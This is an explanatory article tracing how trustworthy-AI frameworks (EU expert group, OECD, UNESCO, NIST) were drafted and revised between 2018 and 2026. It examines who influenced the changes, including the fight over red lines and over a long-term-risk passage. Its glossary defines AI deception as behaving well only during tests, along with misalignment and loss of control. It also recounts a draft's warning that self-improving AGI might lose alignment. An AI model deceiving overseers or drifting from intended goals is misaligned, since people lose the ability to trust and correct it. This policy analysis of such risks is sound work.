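# How definitions of trustworthy AI changed through drafts and public comment, 2018–2026

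## What trustworthy AI means and how frameworks are revised

Governments, international organisations and standards bodies use the term "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people would have good reason to rely on. The term became common in policy writing after April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 people whom the European Commission had appointed the year before, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles the next month. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, issued a third well-known text. Such documents are usually called "frameworks", whether they are guidelines, standards, laws or treaties.

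Drafters rarely finish a framework in one version. They circulate a draft, many invite anyone to respond in writing (public comment), and then they issue a new version. Each round is a revision cycle. Adding or removing a word in one of these rounds can later determine what a company has to test for, so it matters who asked for the change.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted, so either can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. A patient who trusts a doctor with expertly forged diplomas has justified trust that is not well-grounded. Psychologists also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software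 Development* (2025), and they agree with philosophers that both depend on the task. A programmer may sensibly trust an AI assistant to write a test but not trust it to change the company's live database.

Writers on AI often blur the difference between being trustworthy and seeming trustworthy. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces two uses of "trustworthiness" in the literature. Some authors mean an objective attribute of the system, and others mean the user's impression of it. Governments have reason to care about the impression because they want people to adopt AI. In the preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the member governments call trustworthiness "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, analysed roughly 100 sets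 of guidelines and found that most of their writers value trust as a means to AI's benefits. A government with that aim could be content with more trust even if the systems did not improve.

Most philosophers also distinguish trust from reliance. Someone whose alarm clock fails is disappointed but not betrayed, and Ryan (2020) argued on related grounds that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. There is less disagreement that a trustworthy person must be both competent and willing to do what others count on them to do. AI frameworks cover competence at length, under headings such as accuracy and robustness. The nearest machine equivalent of willingness is whether a system pursues the goals its developers and users intended, and the three best-known lists have no entry for it.

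### Definition by list

Drafters usually define trustworthy AI by listing its characteristics. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the HLEG set three broad conditions, that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and then seven requirements. The OECD has five principles, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) has seven characteristics. The table groups these items by subject and gives the OECD's headings as governments revised them in 2024, with one shortened.

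| Subject | EU guidelines (2019) | OECD principles (2024 wording) | NIST framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
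| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values (fairness and privacy included) | Privacy-enhanced |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Same principle as for privacy | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate heading; part of the principle on rights | No entry |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No entry |

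Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, compared the three texts, using the OECD's 2019 wording, and found that they share nine characteristics, including fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. Some of the common ground exists because NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's and copied the OECD's definition of "AI actors", the people and organisations that build or run such systems.

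Across the wider set of guidelines that Reinhardt analysed, no single principle appears everywhere as something that makes AI trustworthy. Reinhardt warns that "trustworthy" is becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good. The guidelines also seldom cover conflicts between principles, such as transparency and privacy. For example, a developer who publishes all of a system's training data exposes the people in it.

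A definition written as a list is also easy to edit. Drafters can add, drop or merge items without changing the term itself. A reader who knows only that two governments endorse "trustworthy AI" therefore knows little about what they mean by it, such as whether either expects human oversight. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and describe trustworthiness as a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it".

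### Frontier-risk concepts

People who study the most capable AI systems, often called frontier systems, have a separate vocabulary for extreme harm. Six of its terms recur in the drafting disputes:

- Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a vast scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.
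- Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended.
- Deception by the system means that it gives people a false picture of its actions, abilities or aims, for example by behaving well only during tests.
- Self-improvement means that AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, possibly faster than people can check the results.
- Help with weapons means that a model gives someone the knowledge or practical guidance they lacked to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

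The terms overlap. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

Their definitions are also less settled than short summaries suggest, and loss of control is the clearest case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as the human operator no longer being able to prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control. A system that its operator cannot stop but the data centre's owner could still unplug meets only the first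 definition, so two drafters could both insert "loss of control" and commit their readers to different things.

These concepts are compatible with the idea of trustworthy AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to a "trustworthy, reliable and secure AI ecosystem" in its subtitle and has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products) goes further. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers of the most capable models always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. EU law calls such dangers systemic risks. The European Commission's press release on the code, quoted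 by ASIS International, lists lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model as examples.

The absence of a frontier-risk concept from a framework is harder to interpret than its presence, because the drafters may have rejected the idea or nobody may have raised it. If a term appears in one draft but not the next, comparing the drafts at least shows that someone removed it.

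### Drafting procedures

The simplest procedure is to appoint a group of experts. A public body picks the members, who debate and write the text, and outsiders have a say only if the group or its sponsor invites them. The sponsor decides whether outsiders see a draft or one another's comments. The HLEG did publish a draft, the European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, in December 2018, and received more than 500 comments through an open consultation. It then let organisations try out the accompanying assessment list from June to December 2019 and report back by survey, interview or online forum.

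A government agency can instead publish a draft with a deadline and invite anyone to comment. NIST (2026) did this on 9 November with a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems, open for comment until 18 December. Its October notice for an information security handbook (NIST, 2026) was typical, with a comment window from 12 October to 4 December, a comment template and an email address. For its AI framework, NIST went through a request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two drafts, and it posted the written comments on its website. Outsiders can therefore compare a comment with the next draft. US agencies must answer significant comments when they make binding rules, but NIST was writing voluntary guidance and had no such duty, so outsiders cannot always learn why it accepted one suggestion and ignored another.

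Negotiation between states is much more closed. Government delegates speak, sometimes with observers from business or civil society present, and drafts circulate among governments. Everyone else has to persuade a delegate. The OECD principles began with an appointed group of over 50 experts, whose names the OECD published. A committee of government representatives then turned the group's output into a draft, approved it at a special meeting in March 2019 and sent it to ministers. The OECD's published account of the process includes no open call for comments on that draft. The OECD (2024) report prepared for ministers before the 2024 revision is marked "For Official Use", although the OECD now links to it from the public text.

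The EU's legislative process is partly open and partly closed. The Commission publishes its proposal and the European Parliament debates amendments in public, but negotiators for the Parliament, the member governments and the Commission settle the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues. A recent package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, took less than six months to go from a proposal on 19 November 2025 to a trilogue agreement on 7 May 2026 (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

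Standards committees are the least open to public comment. In ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most technical standards, each country's standards institute sends delegates, many of them employees of companies in the field, and the institutes vote. A member of the public can comment only through a national institute, if it opens a consultation. Committee drafts go to members, and the public must buy the finished standard. This procedure produced ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation that auditors can certify a company against. It has 38 controls, which are specific measures a company can adopt.

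A framework's legal force does not determine how openly it is drafted. Dhiman notes that the AI Act is binding law, while the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary. Of the two voluntary frameworks, only NIST's was drafted in public.

### Evidence of influence

If a company asks in a public comment for a framework to mention loss of control and the next draft does, the comment may have caused the change, but the timing doesn't prove it. The drafters may have already decided to make the change, or other people may have asked for the same thing. The commenter and the drafters may also have been responding to the same event. For example, the OECD gave generative AI as a reason for its revisions in both 2023 and 2024, and anyone who wrote to it about generative AI in those years was reacting to the same products.

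A revision may also result from a government order. NIST's November 2026 draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where its 2023 framework uses "AI". The change followed President Trump's September order that federal agencies switch terms, as Giella reported, and did not come from public comment.

Comparing drafts also misses influence that causes no change between them. A lobbyist may persuade the drafters to leave a sentence alone, or shape the first draft before anyone else sees it.

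Five kinds of evidence can support a claim that someone caused a change. From strongest to weakest, they are meeting records, the drafters' stated reasons, shared wording, insider testimony, and timing.

Meeting records include minutes, proposed amendments with the proposer's name, and logs of how a committee resolved each comment. People write them at the time, before they know which account of events will favor them. The records still have gaps, because a delegate may propose text that a company wrote, and informal conversations go unrecorded. The most useful records are also the hardest for outsiders to see. ISO committees list every comment beside the committee's response, which is close to ideal evidence, but they share the list only with members.

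The drafters' stated reasons come next, because the drafters know why they made a change. These statements tend to explain the purpose of a change but not who pressed for it. In 2023, the OECD gave a specific reason for changing "real" to "physical" in its definition of an AI system: "clarity and alignment with other international processes". That reason does not identify which government or expert raised the matter. Drafters also like to appear responsive, so a note that identifies the comment it answers is far more useful than general thanks to stakeholders.

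Shared wording is a phrase that is absent from the old draft but appears in both a comment and the new draft. Anyone with the three documents can check for a match, which can't be improved afterwards. The more unusual the phrase, the stronger the evidence that the comment influenced the draft. A match on "human oversight" proves nothing because the phrase has been common since 2019, whereas a match on a long, oddly built sentence that appears in only one comment is hard to explain as coincidence. Even then, the commenter and the drafters may both have copied a third text, as happens with the many definitions that come from the OECD.

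Insiders can fill in what documents leave out, but they remember their own part best and often gain from telling it. On the day the HLEG published its guidelines, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn had been one of the group's 52 members and that Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin had contributed advice. The announcement is good evidence that CSER had access to the group, but it does not identify any sentence that the advice changed. Insiders' testimony deserves more weight when it goes against their own interests or when an opponent confirms it.

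Timing is the weakest evidence that a comment influenced a revision, because nearly every commenter can claim it. It is better for ruling influence out, because a comment cannot have produced wording that the drafters wrote before it arrived.

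## 2018–2019: the European expert group's ethics guidelines

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then policy and investment recommendations for governments. The group had six months from its first meeting to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, lists nine in-person meetings, five of them before the draft came out on 18 December. She concedes that members themselves heavily criticised the timetable.

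Outsiders had even less time. The original deadline for comments was 18 January, according to Umeå University's *Expert Group presents draft ethics guidelines on AI*, and it later moved to 1 February. Even then, the European Commission's *Comments from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines* notes, three church bodies objected to the timing and length of the consultation, which ran over Christmas. The 500 or so comments were not all independent. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, reported that a discussion among its members had led to many individual submissions.

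Counts of the members who came from industry differ. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the group, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society in slides of March 2019 on the European Parliament's website. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, and a group of Swiss academics responded to the consultation with *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (Loi 2019), which gives 24 from business, 17 academics, 5 from civil society and 6 others. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, starts from 23 company members and adds the trade associations to reach 26, exactly half of the group. All agree that there were few ethicists, and Metzinger counted four philosophers.

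The group's rules required it to adopt documents by consensus and to vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did. The members did note on the first page that not all of them agreed with every statement in the text.

### From two components to three

In December 2018, the European Commission's experts gave trustworthy AI two components. One was "ethical purpose", meaning respect for fundamental rights, applicable regulation, and core principles and values. The other was technical robustness, which they included because people with good intentions can still do harm if they build a system badly. The April 2019 text has three components: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's summary of robustness covers the system's social environment as well as its engineering.

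The group's main change was to take the law out of "ethical purpose" and treat it separately. According to Smuha, numerous commenters had complained that the draft mixed up law and ethics, which at best confused readers and at worst suggested that voluntary ethics could stand in for legal duties. The group appointed a small legal task force to go through the text and remove that impression. The group also put more emphasis on the draft's existing point that the guidelines were neither a substitute for legislation nor an attempt to deter it.

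Smuha does not identify the commenters, and people with quite different aims had asked for something similar. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators, agreed with the drafters that robust rules for AI already existed and wanted the final text fully in line with them. Officials from national ministries met the group on 22 January and asked for more guidance on how the document related to existing regulation, according to the European Commission's blog post *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"* (2019). A reader, Eberhard Schnebel, argued in a comment under the post that the idea of an ethical purpose made no sense and would turn ethics into a kind of law. He wanted law, economics and ethics kept clearly apart, and was invited in reply to use the official form.

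The group also moved away from the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". Commenters thought it was too narrow because an ethical framework should cover every AI system used in Europe, including the many that American and Chinese companies build.

### Five principles to four, ten requirements to seven

The draft's five principles were beneficence ("do good"), non-maleficence ("do no harm"), autonomy, justice and explicability. They came from AI4People, a 2018 project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which had borrowed the first four from medical ethics and added explicability for AI. The final text dropped beneficence and listed four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

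Smuha names beneficence as one of the most controversial points in the group and says that the members' disagreements often did not divide industry from everyone else. One difficulty with the principle is that she describes the final four principles as ethical imperatives, and an imperative to do good is very demanding. A spam filter that harms nobody and treats everyone fairly can be acceptable without improving the world. The draft's paragraph on beneficence was also full of rather promotional language, and it included "wealth maximization" among the ways AI could improve well-being.

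Some of the content remained in the requirements, the more concrete list that the drafters derived from the principles. The table matches the two lists by subject.

| Final requirement (April 2019) | Draft requirements (December 2018) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Fundamental rights now a sub-point |
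| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | One heading in place of two |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Access to data now a sub-point |
| Transparency | Transparency | Traceability, formerly a technical method, now a sub-point |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Stakeholder participation, formerly a non-technical method, now a sub-point |
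| Societal and environmental well-being | None | New heading, with material from "do good" and "do no harm" |
| Accountability | Accountability | Auditability, trade-offs and redress now sub-points |

The only new heading is societal and environmental well-being. In the draft, readers "may" consider care for the environment part of avoiding harm. In the final version, it has its own requirement, under which AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations.

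The group merged robustness and safety under one heading, although a well-connected commenter had asked it to keep them separate. The request came from Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, the Cambridge centre that announced its contribution on the day of publication. Their *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* argued that researchers study robustness and safety as separate fields and that the two "work best as stand-alone requirements". This was the only structural request in their submission. The merger may have lost little of substance, since the final heading still covers resilience to attack, fall-back plans and general safety.

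Commenters had more success when they asked about conflicts between principles. In December, the drafters had written that there was no set way to handle such trade-offs. Loi and his co-signatories asked for at least some procedure for weighing principles when people disagree about which comes first. Several others also wanted guidance, and the group added a section on trade-offs, which then became part of the argument over red lines.

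### Red lines

A red line is a use or development of AI that a text rules out without exception. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define some. They held several workshops and produced a list that included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told the journalists that industry representatives then pressed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document.

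All four of those examples are in the public draft, where they make up the first four parts of section 5 in a slightly different order. But that section is titled "Critical concerns raised by AI" and does not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". So the industry members either won this argument before anyone outside the group saw a draft, or won it over working versions that the group never published. Comparing the December and April texts cannot show which happened or who was responsible.

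The December wording already had many exceptions. The heading on scoring covers only scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights", which leaves a lot of room for scoring with consent. A few pages earlier, the drafters had written that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring. In the paragraph on autonomous weapons, they suggested that such weapons might reduce collateral damage, for instance by selectively saving children. At the top of the section, the members said that they had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns, and asked the public for input.

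Some of the input was hostile for reasons unrelated to commercial interest. Loi and his colleagues found the passage on scoring "entirely unclear" and asked what its proposed right to opt out would mean. Email filters score senders to block spam, for example, so a right to opt out could let spammers keep sending. The draft did not yet define scoring precisely enough for a ban.

The claim that industry members removed the term rests on testimony from two members of the group, Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, as the person who made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Matching accounts from members of different constituencies are stronger evidence than one account, although both witnesses were on the losing side and wanted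 binding rules.

Smuha, who had reason to defend the process, replies that the consensus rule kept any one group of stakeholders from imposing its views on the rest. That is true, but the rule also gave each faction a veto, and a red line is the sort of sentence a faction would veto. She observes that disagreements about beneficence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle any intellectual task a person can, crossed stakeholder lines, but she does not say the same about red lines.

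Metzinger overstated the effect of the deletion when he told Klöver and Fanta, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document." Under the new section on trade-offs, certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger had noted on his slides, directly under the line about the missing red lines, that there can be situations without an acceptable trade-off.

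Still, a red line bans everyone in advance from building a certain system, whereas the trade-off passage lets the company that wants to build it decide whether it has reached the limit. The critical concerns also moved. The draft put them in the chapter on rights and principles, as cases where AI might breach those rights and principles. The final version puts them at the back of the document, as examples next to a list of beneficial opportunities.

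### Longer-term concerns

The fifth part of the draft's section 5 was the most disputed passage in the document. The members warned at its start that it had "proven to be highly controversial" among them and asked again for comments. They wrote that all existing AI was specific to one domain and needed well-trained people to specify its targets, but that there were some critical concerns over the longer term. They considered these speculative and perhaps very improbable, but because the possible harm was very high in some instances, they wanted society to keep the concerns in mind and fund research to reduce the uncertainty.

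They named three examples and explained them in footnotes:

- Artificial consciousness means AI systems that have subjective experience. The drafters feared that people could create large amounts of suffering in such systems, and that some of them would need rights. They noted that laboratories in France, the US and Japan were already trying to build one.
- Artificial moral agents are systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them. The drafters' worry was that people would no longer be clearly responsible for what happened.
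- Unsupervised, recursively self-improving AGI is a general system that can build a more powerful successor, which can do the same again. Such a system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same through the process.

The last of these footnotes combines two frontier-risk concepts, self-improvement and misalignment, and describes a mechanism in which the designers get the first system right and the goals drift later. The drafters wrote nothing comparable about deception or help with weapons, and they did not use the phrase "loss of control". Elsewhere they recommended a "fail-safe shutdown" for AI systems, but as an ordinary engineering precaution, giving an attack as the example.

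The final guidelines, published in April, keep a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, in which the group recommends assessing them regularly. Klöver and Fanta reported that month that only a footnote was left of the section, but the footnote belongs to this paragraph. According to their report, it says that some members count strong AI, artificial consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence among the long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic". The final text no longer explains that a self-improving system might lose its alignment, or why.

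Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist at Umeå University, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed in. This claim needs more caution than the one about red lines, because the journalists do not say which member told them and quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. Dignum and Floridi had both co-authored the AI4People paper behind the draft's five principles, so if the report is accurate, the strongest opposition to the passage came from people whose ethical framework the group had adopted.

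Smuha confirms the dispute but does not mention any threats. She writes that no other point caused as much discussion, and that the members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting in March 2019. Most of them accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents were real examples. The published footnote describes this disagreement in almost the same words, so the two accounts support each other. She adds that the commenters were as split as the members.

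Loi and his colleagues were among the opponents. They found no scientific basis for the passage in the document, and they thought that "merely hypothetical ideas of long-term harm" would weaken the respectability and practical relevance of the rest. AlgorithmWatch had signed that comment. A few months later, it published the English translation of Klöver and Fanta's article, in which the loss of the passage is one of the complaints.

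Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of advanced AI, says in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he commented on the draft in January. By his account, he later worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines, but none of it appeared in the final version. He shared Metzinger's view that the group had destroyed the document's real substance "at the level of long-term risks, concrete applications, and case studies".

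Avin and Belfield of CSER, which studies threats to human survival, did not mention the passage in their submission, although the drafters had asked for views on it. They proposed mostly near-term security measures, such as formal verification of software, red teaming (in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses) and protection for whistleblowers. They also cautioned against talking about AI in terms of a "robot apocalypse". They came closest to frontier risk when they suggested that it might sometimes be appropriate to monitor the inputs to AI, such as hardware and talent, much as inspectors monitor fissile material.

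The argument for the passage was that even a small probability of enormous damage justifies some research, since research is cheap. The argument against it was that a company deciding how to test a credit-scoring system gets no help from a paragraph on conscious machines and may take the rest of the document less seriously. The drafters had made this objection easier by asking developers only to take care in AGI research. Their main request was for research money, and that belonged more in the group's second report, which was addressed to governments.

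### The objection to the term

Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as the guidelines came out, called them a compromise he was not proud of and also the best text in the world on the subject. The extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* include his judgment that the guiding idea of trustworthy AI is "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that good, robust AI makes an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

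The group had heard a milder version of this criticism during the consultation. Loi and his co-signatories asked what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether it described the AI, the people behind it, or both. They also noted that developers often retrain their models, and that it is not obvious whether trust in the old version should carry over to the new one. They thought the drafters misunderstood the psychology of trust. In their view, trusting someone means relying on them without checking, so a document that calls for transparency and audits describes something other than trust.

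The drafters changed the text in response. In the final version, they explain that "trustworthy AI" refers to the whole context in which a system operates, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it, throughout its life cycle. Smuha presents this paragraph as a response to the criticism that only people can be trusted.

The HLEG's definition accounts for Metzinger's example of a robust system that a company uses unethically. Such a system fails the "ethical" component, so it is not trustworthy AI. But the term now covers a great deal. IZEW, the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen, found the same problem in AI guidelines generally, which lump together trust in persons, institutions and technology without explaining how each one matters. The HLEG's definition rules out Metzinger's reading of the term, but users deciding whether to trust the program, the company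 or the regulator still have a single term for all three.

### Ethics washing

Metzinger also made a political charge, "ethics washing", which he defined on his slides as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Smuha uses the term more narrowly, for presenting ethical principles as a substitute for regulation in order to avoid binding rules. Both definitions include a motive, which makes the charge hard to prove. A company may join an ethics panel to postpone a law or to learn what is ethical, and the panel's minutes will be much the same in either case.

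Part of the charge concerned marketing, and the drafters' own text supported it. The December draft proposed using ethics as inspiration for "a unique brand of AI", and the official who wrote the Commission's January blog post hoped that trustworthiness would become a European quality mark. Metzinger later explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics. He said Europe had already lost to the US and China in some areas of AI, but if their technology was ethically suspect, trustworthy technology could be Europe's unique selling point. He did not think the idea was wrong, and called the basic European approach exactly right. Still, he had worried about the marketing in 2019, as had the German Evangelical Church, which warned the Commission against using ethics for economic ends.

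Klöver and Fanta report that the group paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time, and they remark that this suited DIGITALEUROPE and its members. It probably did suit them. But in its December draft, the group gave May 2019 as the due date for its second report, which it published on 26 June, so the pause delayed the report by a few weeks. In that report, the group called on governments to explore binding regulation of the "critical concerns". It also wanted them to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before release for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl shared responsibility for drafting the report.

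In reply to the critics, Smuha points out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so complaints about that should go to the Commission, not the experts. She also notes that many EU laws already applied to AI, that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones, and that Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. In her view, critics who treat ethics guidelines as a failed attempt at law are themselves confusing law and ethics.

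Metzinger was an interested party. He sat on the group for the European University Association, which represents some 850 universities, and his slides proposed spending 12.5 percent of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities. He made a similar case at the association's annual conference, telling university leaders to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry", as Times Higher Education reported. He may still be right about what happened in the room, but his interest is a reason to rely on him more for events that others confirm, such as the fight over red lines, than for other people's motives.

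Within von der Leyen's 100 days, on 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper, which is a discussion document rather than a bill. Two months later, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the expert group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The introduction to the German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, raised the question of whether the group's ethicists had only been a fig leaf. In April 2021, the Commission proposed a binding AI law that drew on the seven requirements.

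## 2019–2024: the OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation

In early 2019, while the HLEG was revising its guidelines, the OECD's member governments negotiated their own principles for trustworthy AI without an open comment round. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, began work a year later and invited public comment on its experts' first draft. Both texts are recommendations, which commit governments politically but not legally.

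### An expert group and a committee

In May 2018, the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form a group of experts to work out principles that would encourage trust in AI and its adoption. According to the OECD, the group included members from government, business, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee's government delegates turned the group's final paper into the text that ministers adopted in May 2019, and the G20 countries drew their own AI principles from it a month later.

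The OECD calls this process participatory, which fairly describes the group's membership. But there is no file of public submissions to compare with the final text. An organisation concerned about extreme risk, such as CSER, could influence the text only through a group member or a government delegate.

The governments defined five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors", but left "trustworthy AI" undefined, so the five principles have to serve as its definition. In the preamble, they hoped to turn AI trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", an idea close to the European brand that Metzinger and others disliked. Their safety principle called for systems that function properly in normal use and foreseeable misuse and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". None of the five principles included a concept of frontier risk.

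### The definition of an AI system

The first revision changed only the definition of an AI system. The OECD explains that "a window of opportunity was identified" in 2023, but doesn't say what the window was or who identified it. The committee approved new wording on 16 October, and the OECD's Council adopted it on 8 November. EU negotiators were then finishing the AI Act, which took over the new definition, so the window may have been that law's timetable.

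| Part of the definition | 2019 | November 2023 | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | To clarify that objectives may be either |
| Method | Not described | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | To stress the role of input, from people or machines |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | To cover generative AI |
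| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Clarity and consistency with other international texts |
| Variation | "varying levels of autonomy" | Levels of "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep evolving after release |

For frontier risk, the most interesting change is the removal of "human-defined". The new definition has room for a misaligned goal that a system picks up in training, which had no obvious place in the 2019 definition. The OECD did not mention misalignment among its reasons, though, and a simpler explanation is that it wanted the definition to cover chatbots, which learn from text without anyone writing down a full list of their objectives.

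### The 2024 revision and the safety clause

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024. In December 2023, it had sent the government delegates on its AI working party a questionnaire that included questions about the main risks from advanced AI models, taken from a survey of the G7 governments. Governments had a draft to comment on, but the public again did not. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Commission passed the revised text to EU member governments on 19 April, two weeks before ministers adopted it.

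| Subject | 2019 principles | May 2024 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Explanations | "plain and easy-to-understand information" for people challenging an outcome | The same kind of information "where feasible and useful" |
| False information | Not mentioned | "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" |
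| Stopping a system | Not mentioned | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |
| Bias | "bias" | "harmful bias" |

Some of these changes reduce what developers are expected to do. Developers now need to give people a plain explanation only where it is feasible and useful, a change the OECD describes as a clarification. They also need to manage only harmful bias. But they should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations as well.

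The clause on stopping a system is new and calls for mechanisms that apply "if AI systems risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". In announcing the revision on 3 May, the OECD (2024) attributed it to general-purpose and generative AI and listed safety among the challenges, along with privacy, intellectual property and information integrity. In its note on the revised text, the OECD explains the clause as a response to "safety concerns". Neither the announcement nor the note mentions loss of control.

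The OECD's (2024) report for ministers is more specific. It justifies the clause by citing discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a main topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This reason appears in only one paragraph of the body, and the executive summary mentions only mechanisms to deal with "potential harm or undesired behavior".

The clause closely matches the concept of loss of control, since people who have lost control of a system can no longer count on overriding, repairing or decommissioning it. But a reader of the published principles alone would not guess the connection, because the same words fit a faulty credit-scoring program. The clause is also qualified by "as appropriate" and does not say who is responsible, whereas the neighbouring principles on transparency and accountability set out what "AI actors" should do.

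This is good evidence of why the clause exists, because the drafters gave their reason in writing before ministers adopted it. The evidence of who asked for it is much weaker, since the report does not identify who proposed it. The UK is an obvious candidate because it hosted the summit, but Korea and France were preparing summits of their own.

### UNESCO: from six values to four

In November 2019, UNESCO's member states commissioned a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The text went through three main versions, shaped in turn by 24 independent experts, a public consultation and the member states.

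| Subject | May 2020, expert group | September 2020, after consultation | November 2021, adopted by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | One of six values | An "outcome" of applying the principles | Still an outcome, and "essential" |
| Who monitors AI systems | States and private companies | Governments, companies, independent civil society and others | "the relevant stakeholders as appropriate" |
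| Safety principle | Research on "long-term AI" to avoid "catastrophic harms" | Neither phrase | Neither phrase |
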